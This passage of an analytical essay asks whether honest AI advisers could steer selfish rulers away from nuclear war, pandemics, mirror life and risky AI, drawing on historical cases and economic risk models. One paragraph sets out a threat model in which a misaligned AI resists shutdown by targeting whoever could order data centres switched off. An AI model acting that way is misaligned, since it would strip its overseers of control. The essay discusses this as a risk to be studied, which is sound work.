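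Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, supports Ermarth with evidence from the Warsaw Pact side. East Germany's defence minister told his party leader that Able Archer would proceed much as in previous years. East German officers knew the script in advance, including the point at which NATO would pretend to use nuclear weapons. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. A month before it began, a KGB research institute was still responsible for RYaN, and the head of East German foreign intelligence thought RYaN was a waste of time. Several Soviet generals later said they had seen no immediate threat, and one couldn't understand why his interviewer kept asking about this exercise.

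Miles also reports why the generals were calm. According to General Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff, Soviet officers listened every hour to a test signal on the system NATO would use to release its nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order. Andrian Danilevich, another strategist on the General Staff, thought the KGB had exaggerated the tension because it did not understand military affairs. If these recollections are accurate, the officers with the best information were the least frightened, which fits the view that AI advisers could help by keeping leaders better informed.

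Both sides of the dispute quote Viktor Yesin, who helped direct Soviet medium-range missiles in 1983. He said that his superiors knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not fully rule out a real strike, and that his missiles and other nuclear forces went on combat alert. If he was right, the alert went beyond the air units that Ermarth had based his argument on. Yesin added that his forces never came close to launching and that the tension was lower than in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

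The politicians' fears are harder to assess than the generals'. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in *Pravda* on 19 November that NATO's exercises were becoming difficult to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. That may have been a sincere fear or part of a campaign against the new missiles, since one of Andropov's aides later admitted that "we scared our own people". The available Politburo minutes mention no fear of an attack, but Andropov was making his important decisions from a hospital bed. A CIA study, first published by the National Security Archive in 2025, leaves open how far the war scare was real and how far parts of the Soviet government had manufactured it.

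The Archive, which has done the most to publicise the danger, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Ermarth and Miles are probably right that nobody in Moscow was about to order one. The Board still seems right in its narrower claim that some Soviet forces prepared for an attack nobody was planning, and that Washington failed to notice these preparations. Most of the disagreement about how close war came depends on what would have happened if Perroots had recommended an alert, which is unknown.

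### How often might a false alarm start a war?

Petrov's alarm was one of several false alarms. In 1979 somebody at the American warning centre ran a training tape on the live computers by mistake, and they showed a large Soviet attack. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false reports of missiles. In 1995 the Russians mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket on their radar for a missile launched from a submarine.

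Both countries guard against such errors by checking whether satellites and radar both detect a launch. As Barrett points out, this works well against a fault in one kind of sensor, such as sunlight on a satellite. It cannot catch a faulty chip later in the warning system, or show that a rocket is harmless if both kinds of sensor detect it.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate how often a false alarm would lead the United States or Russia to launch. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause a disaster. Each type of false alarm i occurs at some average rate xᵢ per year. It starts a war only if several other things also go wrong, with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on. The expected number of wars per year is then

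λ = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …

and the chance of at least one war in a year is 1 − e^(−λ).

The model takes its alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983. Low-level alarms occurred between 43 and 255 times a year, and alarms serious enough for a formal threat assessment occurred either twice a year or not at all. A few of these serious alarms might go on to the president or his Russian counterpart. The model puts the annual chance of a crisis between the two countries between 0 and 6%, with 2% most likely, and assumes that a crisis lasts from 13 to 30 days. During a crisis, even a low-level alarm can go to the leader if nobody has resolved it in time. The model also includes terrorist nuclear attacks that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but these matter much less than ordinary false alarms.

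The least certain input is the leader's own decision. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which an American or Russian leader had explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm, and that leader held back. For quiet periods they therefore used a range of launch probabilities that averages one third. They had no cases from a crisis, so there they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages one half. With hardly any data behind them, these averages mostly reflect the statistical method and are little evidence about real leaders. An adviser would be trying to improve this same decision.

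With these inputs, the average estimate is a 2% chance of inadvertent war each year, and the median is 0.9%. The 90% uncertainty range runs from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

Barrett and colleagues then tested two precautions. One is to keep missile submarines far from the other country's coast, so that their missiles take longer to arrive. The other is to take nuclear forces off high alert half the time, without letting the other side know when. The table gives the median annual probability of war under each.

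| Precaution | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines helps because it gives people more time to check an alarm. In the model, if they have w minutes and an alarm takes y minutes on average to resolve, the chance that it is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). A typical y is 3.5 minutes. In a crisis, Russian officers would have about 16 minutes to check an alarm about a missile from the American mainland, and only 1% of such alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. If the alarm were about a missile from a nearby submarine, they would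 have at most a minute, and at least 75% of alarms would still be unresolved.

Both precautions carry risks. The other country has to believe that the submarines have moved, and a government that promised to keep them away could bring them back for a surprise attack. A country that learned to detect when its rival's forces were off alert would know when to strike.

The absence of a war so far is weak evidence for which estimate is right. Even if the true risk were 2% a year, the chance of avoiding war for the 37 years the model covers would be about 47%. The alarm records are also more than forty years old, because the American warning command stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think they probably overstated the chances of a crisis and of nuclear terrorism, but also left out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges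 and trends than to any single figure.

### Which mistakes could better advice have corrected?

The leaders' own mistakes in 1983 were about intentions. Soviet leaders suspected a surprise attack that nobody was planning, and American officials told Reagan that the suspicion was probably an act. Both beliefs lasted for months or years, long enough for advisers to question them. An adviser to Andropov could have pointed out that full blood banks are weak evidence of war, and that an officer ordered to look for signs of an attack will probably report some. An adviser to Reagan could have reminded him that the fear might be genuine. Either leader could have benefited from such advice without caring about the other's people, as long as he wanted his own country to survive.

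The false alarms were different because machines and operators made the mistakes, and people well below the leader usually caught them within minutes. Better judgment by Andropov would not have prevented sunlight from triggering a satellite's false alarm. Petrov and Perroots both made good decisions with little help from their superiors, and the Board noted that American officers in Europe had received no guidance about the change in Soviet thinking.

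But leaders decide, years in advance, where submarines patrol, how quickly missiles must be ready to fire and how much to spend on warning systems. By Barrett and colleagues' figures, one country would cut the median risk by almost half if it moved its submarines, even if its rival did not. A selfish ruler who understood this would have a strong reason to consider the move, and could do so when there was no alarm. An AI adviser might do more good then than in the few minutes after an alarm, when the leader has to rely on whatever system previous leaders chose.

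### AI in warning and command

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command and warning network. Existing systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that AI could improve how they process and verify information and present it to decision-makers. Progress seems slow. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp report in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

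Few people propose letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of that decision, and an American defence law for 2025 calls for the same. But SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds no consensus among governments on what human control means in practice. The term could cover a president who has three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

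AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the most developed argument that AI is nonetheless making nuclear war more likely. The first reason is the arms race. China has deterred the United States for decades with far fewer warheads, and today has about 600 against 3,700. Many leaders think AI is different because whoever falls behind might never catch up, so they see every advance by a rival as a possible catastrophe. The second reason is miscalculation. Analysts can count warheads, but they can't easily tell how good a rival's AI is or what it would do in battle. Faked images have also already misled heads of state. The third reason is speed. AI helps new gliding missiles manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later. This could cut the time to decide on a response from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

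Warning times can already be very short, as the figures for submarines show, but AI could make such short times much more common. It could also speed up the checking of alarms. The formula of Barrett and colleagues allows a rough comparison of the two effects, because its result depends only on the ratio of the time available to the time needed. If new missiles cut a 16-minute warning to 5 minutes, the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline rises from 1% to 24%. If AI then halves the average checking time, the share falls to 6%, which is still about six times what it was before the new missiles. This calculation assumes that AI raises no new false alarms and that no enemy learns to deceive it.

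Military AI may speed up decisions even if governments keep it out of nuclear systems. SIPRI (2025) warns that AI tools for conventional forces could push leaders to react faster in a crisis, and so make errors that lead to nuclear escalation. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, independent audits of AI in nuclear operations, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Moving away from prompt retaliation would give leaders more time whether or not the AI worked well.

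Good intelligence about an enemy's missiles also makes them easier to attack, which is a harder problem for the argument. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing American interest in using AI to predict launches and find ways to disable missiles on the ground. In 1983 an honest adviser could have told Andropov that his fear of a surprise attack was mistaken. But if the United States could reliably destroy its rivals' missiles before launch, an honest adviser in Moscow or Beijing would have to say the fear was at least partly justified.

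## Do rulers lose from pandemics, and would better judgment stop one?

A pandemic may harm a ruler much less than a nuclear war would. Some rulers did catch COVID-19. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, went into intensive care in April 2020, and Ambrose Dlamini, the prime minister of Eswatini, died that December after testing positive. But rulers get better care than other people. Donald Trump received an experimental antibody treatment that hardly anyone else could get, and he left hospital after three nights.

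No ruler could avoid the economic damage so easily. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, and Shulman put the total cost at more than $10 trillion in his interview with 80,000 Hours. How much this hurts a ruler personally depends on whether anyone can remove them from power for it.

Voters could remove Trump. Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth (2021), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 US Presidential Election*, compared his results across American counties. To isolate the effect of infections from other differences between counties, they used the location of meat-processing plants, where the virus spread easily. They found that more cases reduced Trump's vote, and calculated that he would probably have won with 5% fewer cases. The election was close enough for many small changes to have reversed it, but a president who cared only about winning still had a strong reason to want fewer infections.

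At first, strict measures did not reduce support for leaders either. In *The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support*, Bol, Giani and colleagues (2021) used a survey that was under way in fifteen West European countries when lockdowns began. People who answered after a lockdown began were somewhat more likely to favour the party of their prime minister or president than people who answered before.

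Rulers who don't face competitive elections had less to fear. Xi Jinping began a third term as leader of China's Communist Party in October 2022, while Chinese cities were still going in and out of lockdown. North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 and didn't admit to an outbreak until May 2022. Its trade with China fell by about four-fifths in the first year, which must have caused great hardship. But Kim Jong Un stayed in power, so COVID-19 was much less clearly a shared-interest catastrophe for him than it was for Trump.

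Rulers would find it harder to wait out a far deadlier disease in isolation. Even in a sealed compound, a ruler depends on guards, farmers and power-station workers, and the next vaccine may take much longer than the eleven months the first COVID-19 vaccines took. So the worse the pandemic, the closer a ruler's interests are to everyone else's.

### How AI advisers might have changed COVID-19

Years before the outbreak, experts knew that coronaviruses were dangerous. Shulman thinks governments should have been willing to spend up to about $100 billion a year on preventing pandemics, for example on networks to detect new diseases. That figure is reasonable for society, because a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of starting in any year has an average annual cost of $100 billion.

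A selfish president would weigh this differently, because at 1% a year, the chance of a pandemic during a four-year term is about 4%. The president would have to find $400 billion and would most likely have no benefit to point to at the next election. American voters don't seem to reward preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. An honest adviser who considered only the next election might well tell the president to spend the money on something else.

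The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan. Local officials who fear blame have reasons to hide bad news, and Shulman suggests that AI could counter this in two ways. AI advisers in Beijing could work out what was happening from hospital reports and newspapers, and forecast what an epidemic would cost the party. AI advisers to the local officials could recommend whatever best served the country as a whole. An official who followed such advice would have an excuse if anyone complained about any resulting panic.

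Better forecasting might have served local leaders in Wuhan as well as the public. In early January 2020, police there reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. The following month, Beijing dismissed the party chiefs of the city and its province. *Effect of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to Contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimated that acting one week earlier would have cut the number of cases in China by 66%, and acting three weeks earlier by 95%. Even the remaining 5% of cases might have been enough to carry the virus abroad.

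But local officials did not cause all of the delay. According to internal documents described in *China Didn't Warn Public of Likely Pandemic for 6 Key Days* (Associated Press, 2020), the head of China's national health commission privately told provincial officials on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003. The government did not tell the public that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, six days later. Beijing already knew enough to be alarmed. An adviser could still have helped by forecasting how silence would harm the party, but the leadership had other reasons for silence, and Xi's third term suggests that it suffered less than Shulman supposes.

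Shulman imagines a US president whose adviser forecasts how each policy will affect his re-election. The adviser's first recommendation would have been to get working tests into use. Shulman blames the Centers for Disease Control for sending out a faulty test while preventing anyone else from testing. The agency did send out a faulty test, but the rules that held other laboratories back were mainly those of the Food and Drug Administration, which relaxed them on 29 February. A president who wanted more tests could have pressed both agencies.

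It is less certain that ignorance of the virus held President Trump back. He told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu, and in March that he had wanted to play it down to avoid a panic. He may instead have lacked an accurate forecast of the political consequences. The study of county results suggests that such a forecast would have favoured action. But forecasters would have had to predict a close election nine months ahead, which is much harder than predicting that an epidemic will grow.

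Vaccines are Shulman's best example, because the president's interest matched the public's. Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and his government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid manufacturers to start production before the trials had finished. Shulman thinks spending at least ten times as much would have been worthwhile. His imagined adviser would also have proposed challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease, and would have pointed out each committee that left a decision until after the weekend.

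On 9 November 2020, six days after the US presidential election, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked. It is doubtful that challenge trials could have brought this forward by months, since the first deliberate COVID-19 infections of volunteers, in Britain, began only in March 2021. Shulman would reply that an adviser could have foreseen and removed the causes of that delay.

A president in a hurry to approve a vaccine could also be dangerous. In October 2020 the Food and Drug Administration asked vaccine makers for two months of safety data on at least half of their trial participants, which made approval before the election practically impossible. If the vaccine had caused a serious side effect that appeared only after several weeks, an adviser who cared only about winning might have recommended approving it anyway and letting the harm emerge after the vote. The vaccines turned out to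 be safe enough that speed served everyone, but the president's desire to win did not guarantee that.

### Opponents who gain from delay

If a fast vaccine helps the president, the opposition benefits from a delay. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, asked him whether the president's opponents would therefore ask their own advisers how to slow the vaccine down.

Shulman accepts that politicians sometimes create failures that the public will blame on someone else. But he argues that most people would find it horrible to prolong a pandemic for votes, so the tactic works only while voters can't see who is responsible. Voters with honest AI advisers could ask which party had caused the delay and which would leave them better off in four years. He thinks that if even 5% of voters switched sides because of the answers, the political effect would be enormous.

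This is a good answer, but it adds a requirement to the argument. The original argument involved only a selfish ruler who privately consults a good adviser, and now a fair number of voters must also trust good advisers. That would also repair the case for prevention, since informed voters might reward a president for preventing a pandemic. Shulman notes that many people prefer news that flatters their side, and that AI could make propaganda for fringe views far more abundant and polished. His best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public understanding.

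Vaccine refusal shows the difficulty. Shulman suggests that even an AI built by conservatives would tell them that hostility to vaccines was killing conservative voters. *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz, 2023) supports the premise. It found that once all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Yet when Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. A politician in that position may understand the facts and still find it safer to change the subject.

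### A state that hid its own accident

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax into the air, killing at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, the KGB took away hospital records, and Soviet doctors were still repeating that explanation to American audiences in 1988.

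President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The wind had blown in that direction on only one day that fitted the timing of the illnesses.

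The accident did not persuade the leadership to stop. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and Moscow is some 1,400 kilometres away, so the rulers were never in danger from the leak. Their main risk was being caught breaking the treaty, and they reduced it by lying. In the earlier arithmetic, L was small for them and very large for the people of Sverdlovsk. An adviser who correctly estimated the chance of another such accident might still not have changed their decision.

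The programme also worked on smallpox, which does spread between people and could have reached Moscow. It ran that risk partly because many of its people wrongly believed that the United States had lied about renouncing biological weapons in 1969. Ken Alibek, a senior official, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this too until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of an offensive weapons programme. He left the Soviet programme soon afterwards. Better intelligence about the Americans twenty years earlier would have weakened the military case for the programme, although some of its supporters would have wanted the weapons anyway.

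### Scientists who stopped

All known life builds its proteins from molecules of one "handedness" and its DNA from molecules of the other. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would reverse both. In 2019, the American government's main science funder awarded nearly $4 million to teams that hoped to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The same year, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological dangers, including mirror life (Ornes, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

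Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, December 2024), thirty-eight scientists warned that they could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought countermeasures could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Closed borders and a private vaccine would be of little use to a ruler whose country's crops were dying.

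Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had wanted to build the organisms themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that enthusiasm faded once synthetic biologists discussed the goal with scientists in other fields. They dropped an ambition after learning something from outside their own expertise, which is close to what an AI adviser is supposed to bring about.

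This took a long time, however. Scientists had raised the same concern in 1992, but funders in America, China and Europe later supported the work anyway (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). A detailed 299-page technical report, which some of the field's own leaders had helped to write, seems to have made the difference in 2024.

The scientists also gave up unusually little by stopping, because they could keep their careers and most of their research. Adamala and colleagues judged that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and that their benefits were limited, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, by other means. With G so small and L so large, even a selfish scientist's risk threshold would be tiny. These scientists were probably not selfish, so their decision is only partial evidence about how selfish people would act.

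The warning may be wrong. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly and die out. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, says researchers should now test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. They can do this without building any. If Ellington is right, the scientists who gave the warning overestimated the danger, but their mistake has done them little harm.

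Institutions have followed slowly. In 2025 several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, in California, signed a statement that nobody should create it unless research shows convincingly that the risks are not severe. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a global moratorium. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, reports that a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" in March 2026, and that the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms in July. Scientists met in Singapore in late September to discuss further rules. There is no binding global ban, and funding rules don't cover most privately financed work.

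The science needed to make mirror bacteria is advancing. Researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026 that they had assembled a synthetic cell, of ordinary handedness, that could grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times also cites a warning by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. So AI might help a government understand the danger, but it could also help someone else create it.

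The scientists who wrote the 2024 warning told Ireland that they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror bacteria. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. They suggest that a scientist or government might go ahead because they reject the warnings, believe they could control the risks, or expect mirror life to make a controllable weapon.

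If the warnings are correct, all three reasons are factual mistakes, and an adviser could help with each. The case is a clear example of the unilateralist's curse, since one optimistic laboratory could cause the catastrophe even if all the others held back. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work openly with China and to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. That advice makes sense for a selfish government too, because it would gain nothing by being the first to build an organism it couldn't control.

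### Accidents and attacks

The Sverdlovsk release was a laboratory accident that nobody in charge wanted, and a ruler who might suffer from the next one has a reason to prevent it. Adamala and colleagues point out that human error and equipment failure cause accidents fairly regularly, even in laboratories with the strictest precautions. A leader who wrongly thinks such laboratories are almost perfectly safe may approve too many dangerous experiments, and accurate advice could correct that mistake. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, but neither explanation requires anyone to have intended a pandemic.

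A deliberate release is different when the group behind it wants mass death, because a more accurate forecast of the deaths makes the attack more attractive. Better judgment can also make the attack more likely to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had earlier tried to spread disease and failed, partly because of its own technical errors. If an obedient AI had corrected those errors, the earlier attacks could have killed a great many people.

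States that want biological weapons fall in between. A government that hopes to harm only its enemies may be wrong to think it can confine an epidemic to them, and learning this would give it a selfish reason to stop. But if it could protect its own people, perhaps with a vaccine that nobody else had, the attack would be a conflicting-interest catastrophe, and an honest adviser would have to tell the government that it could protect them.

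Good advice will not deter people who want everyone dead, but it may help governments stop them. A selfish president could be a victim of a deliberate pandemic, and so has reason to pay for disease detection, make companies check who is ordering synthetic DNA, and keep the most capable AI systems from helping with weapons. But these measures depend on the president being willing to spend money now to guard against an attack that may come after the next election.

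## Would a selfish ruler who saw the danger clearly hold back from risky AI?

Rulers can avoid many epidemics by isolating themselves, but they could not so easily escape the consequences if people lost control of a powerful AI. Rulers have power because other people carry out their orders. As armies, police forces and ministries hand more of this work to AI, rulers come to depend on the AI instead. If it stopped following orders, a president might remain in office but have no power.

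A ruler would also be in more danger than most people. Whatever goals a misaligned AI had, it could not achieve them if somebody switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that. Anyone who could order the army to shut down the data centres would be an obvious target. Even if the AI left the ruler alive, the ruler would lose the power he or she had spent a lifetime acquiring.

Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, argues that hurrying to build risky AI could be a blunder even for someone who cares only about winning. She wrote in Time in 2023 that a side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race "may be advanced AI itself". To illustrate what she calls a "race to destruction", she imagines a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks that Bob may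 sprint, and that it would be safer to sprint first because Bob is clumsier.

Grace argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people can race even when it is against their own interests. The fact that companies and governments are racing to build AI therefore doesn't show that racing is in their interests, as many people assume. She compares them to several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody inside knows whether the horse holds treasure or soldiers, no matter how many cities do this.

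Suppose, for simplicity, that one ruler can build a powerful AI and nobody else is close. This ruler has no reason to rush, but must still decide whether to build it at all. Grace's argument doesn't settle that, because she claims only that building it may end in disaster. The answer depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the ruler wants what the AI could provide.

### What would more wealth be worth?

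In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for what AI might give them. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year instead of the usual 2% or so, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones admits he made up the 1%. People choose how many years to run the AI before they turn it off.

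Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v < g,

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth in consumption, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, who consumes roughly $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000. With a 1% risk, the cost is 6% and the gain is 10%, so people should start. With a 2% risk, the cost is 12%, so they should never start.

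As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so they should eventually stop running the AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which Jones measures with a number γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

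In his second model, AI can cause extinction only at the moment people switch it on. The model also includes a case in which AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
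|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last (γ = 2) | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last (γ = 3) | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

Jones finds the first row unappealing, and much economics research uses values of γ above 1. In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because the benefit anyone can get from wealth is limited. The benefit of longer life has no such limit in the model. People are risking years of life to gain more, so a large gain can justify a large risk.

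Jones wrote about society as a whole, but population size cancels out in his first model because everyone shares both the gain and the danger. The same reasoning therefore fits a selfish ruler who expects to die if everyone else does. The main difference is that rulers are usually rich. If γ is 2, Jones's formulas imply that a ruler who consumes ten times as much as the average American should accept a risk of at most 0.7% in exchange for unlimited wealth, compared with 7% for the average person. If AI would also halve the death rate, the ruler's limit rises to about 25%.

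So a greedy ruler who understood the danger would probably hold back, but one who was afraid of dying might not. Jones's calculation also leaves out power, and some people may keep wanting more power however much they have.

### What would a longer life be worth?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers much larger gains in life expectancy. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette as many writers have, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only the interests of people now alive.

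Suppose the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, so that everybody faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

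The 97% limit assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. In later models Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, a rate economists often use. Applying that rate to this first model lowers the limit to about 44%, which is still a huge risk but much less than the 97% critics usually quote.

A ruler need not choose between now and never. If safety researchers are making progress, waiting makes the launch safer, but the ruler might die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the ruler's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and r the rate at which research reduces the danger. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, which has no discounting, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

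(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

For the average person, this works out at about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait is about nine years.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) compares humanity's interest with a selfish ruler's. If humanity cares only about survival and otherwise faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, it should wait to launch AI until the risk from it falls to about 1%. A selfish ruler also faces personal dangers, so it is in their interest to launch sooner. Binder points out that safety research can therefore backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. A ruler who will accept a risk of up to 19% would then launch at once, although humanity would be better off waiting.

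A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that the paper's calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it in support of going faster. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any policy. These are good reasons not to base public policy on it, but they matter much less here, because a selfish ruler would also ignore future generations and other people's rights.

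In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and worries that at 58 he may not reach 65 because AI will kill him first. Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 25 years left to live should wait until the risk falls to about 27%. If Häggström thinks the present risk is higher than that, even a selfish person in his position would also want to wait.

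### Old and ill rulers

Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, because they have fewer years to lose and less time to wait. The next table applies his formula to three rulers, again assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year. Eight years is roughly how much longer an 80-year-old American man can expect to live.

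| Years the ruler expects to live without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 13 years |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 8 | 54% | none | none |

A selfish ruler with eight years left should therefore launch the AI at once, even if the chance of killing everyone is 50%. The same would be true of a younger ruler whose illness left eight years to live.

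This matters because many powerful people are old. In November 2026 Donald Trump is 80, Vladimir Putin 74 and Xi Jinping 73. In September 2025 a live microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. The conversation suggests they are interested in living longer, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to do so.

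An old ruler might also hold back because new treatments would take time. If they arrived ten years after the launch, a ruler who expected to live eight more years would have only about a 29% chance of surviving to receive them. With a 3% discount rate, this delay lowers the highest risk the ruler should accept from about 80% to about 46%, if the alternative is never launching.

An old ruler may also have a personal reason to wait if they love someone younger, such as a grandchild. Bostrom thinks that such feelings roughly cancel out across society, since young people also want their parents to live, but they don't cancel out for a single old ruler.

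Even a ruler with no such attachments may gain from a short delay. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. If researchers could cut the risk by 90% a year, the ruler with eight years left should wait about a year, which would lower the risk from 50% to 5%. An adviser could use this argument to persuade an impatient ruler to wait a year without appealing to anyone else's welfare.

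Better medicine would also make a selfish ruler more willing to wait. Bostrom describes a treatment, developed without superintelligence, that would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to be alive in fifty years, so they could wait that long for a safer launch. An adviser to an old ruler might therefore recommend spending heavily on ageing research, which would offer some of the same benefits at far less risk.

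### What can an adviser say when experts disagree?

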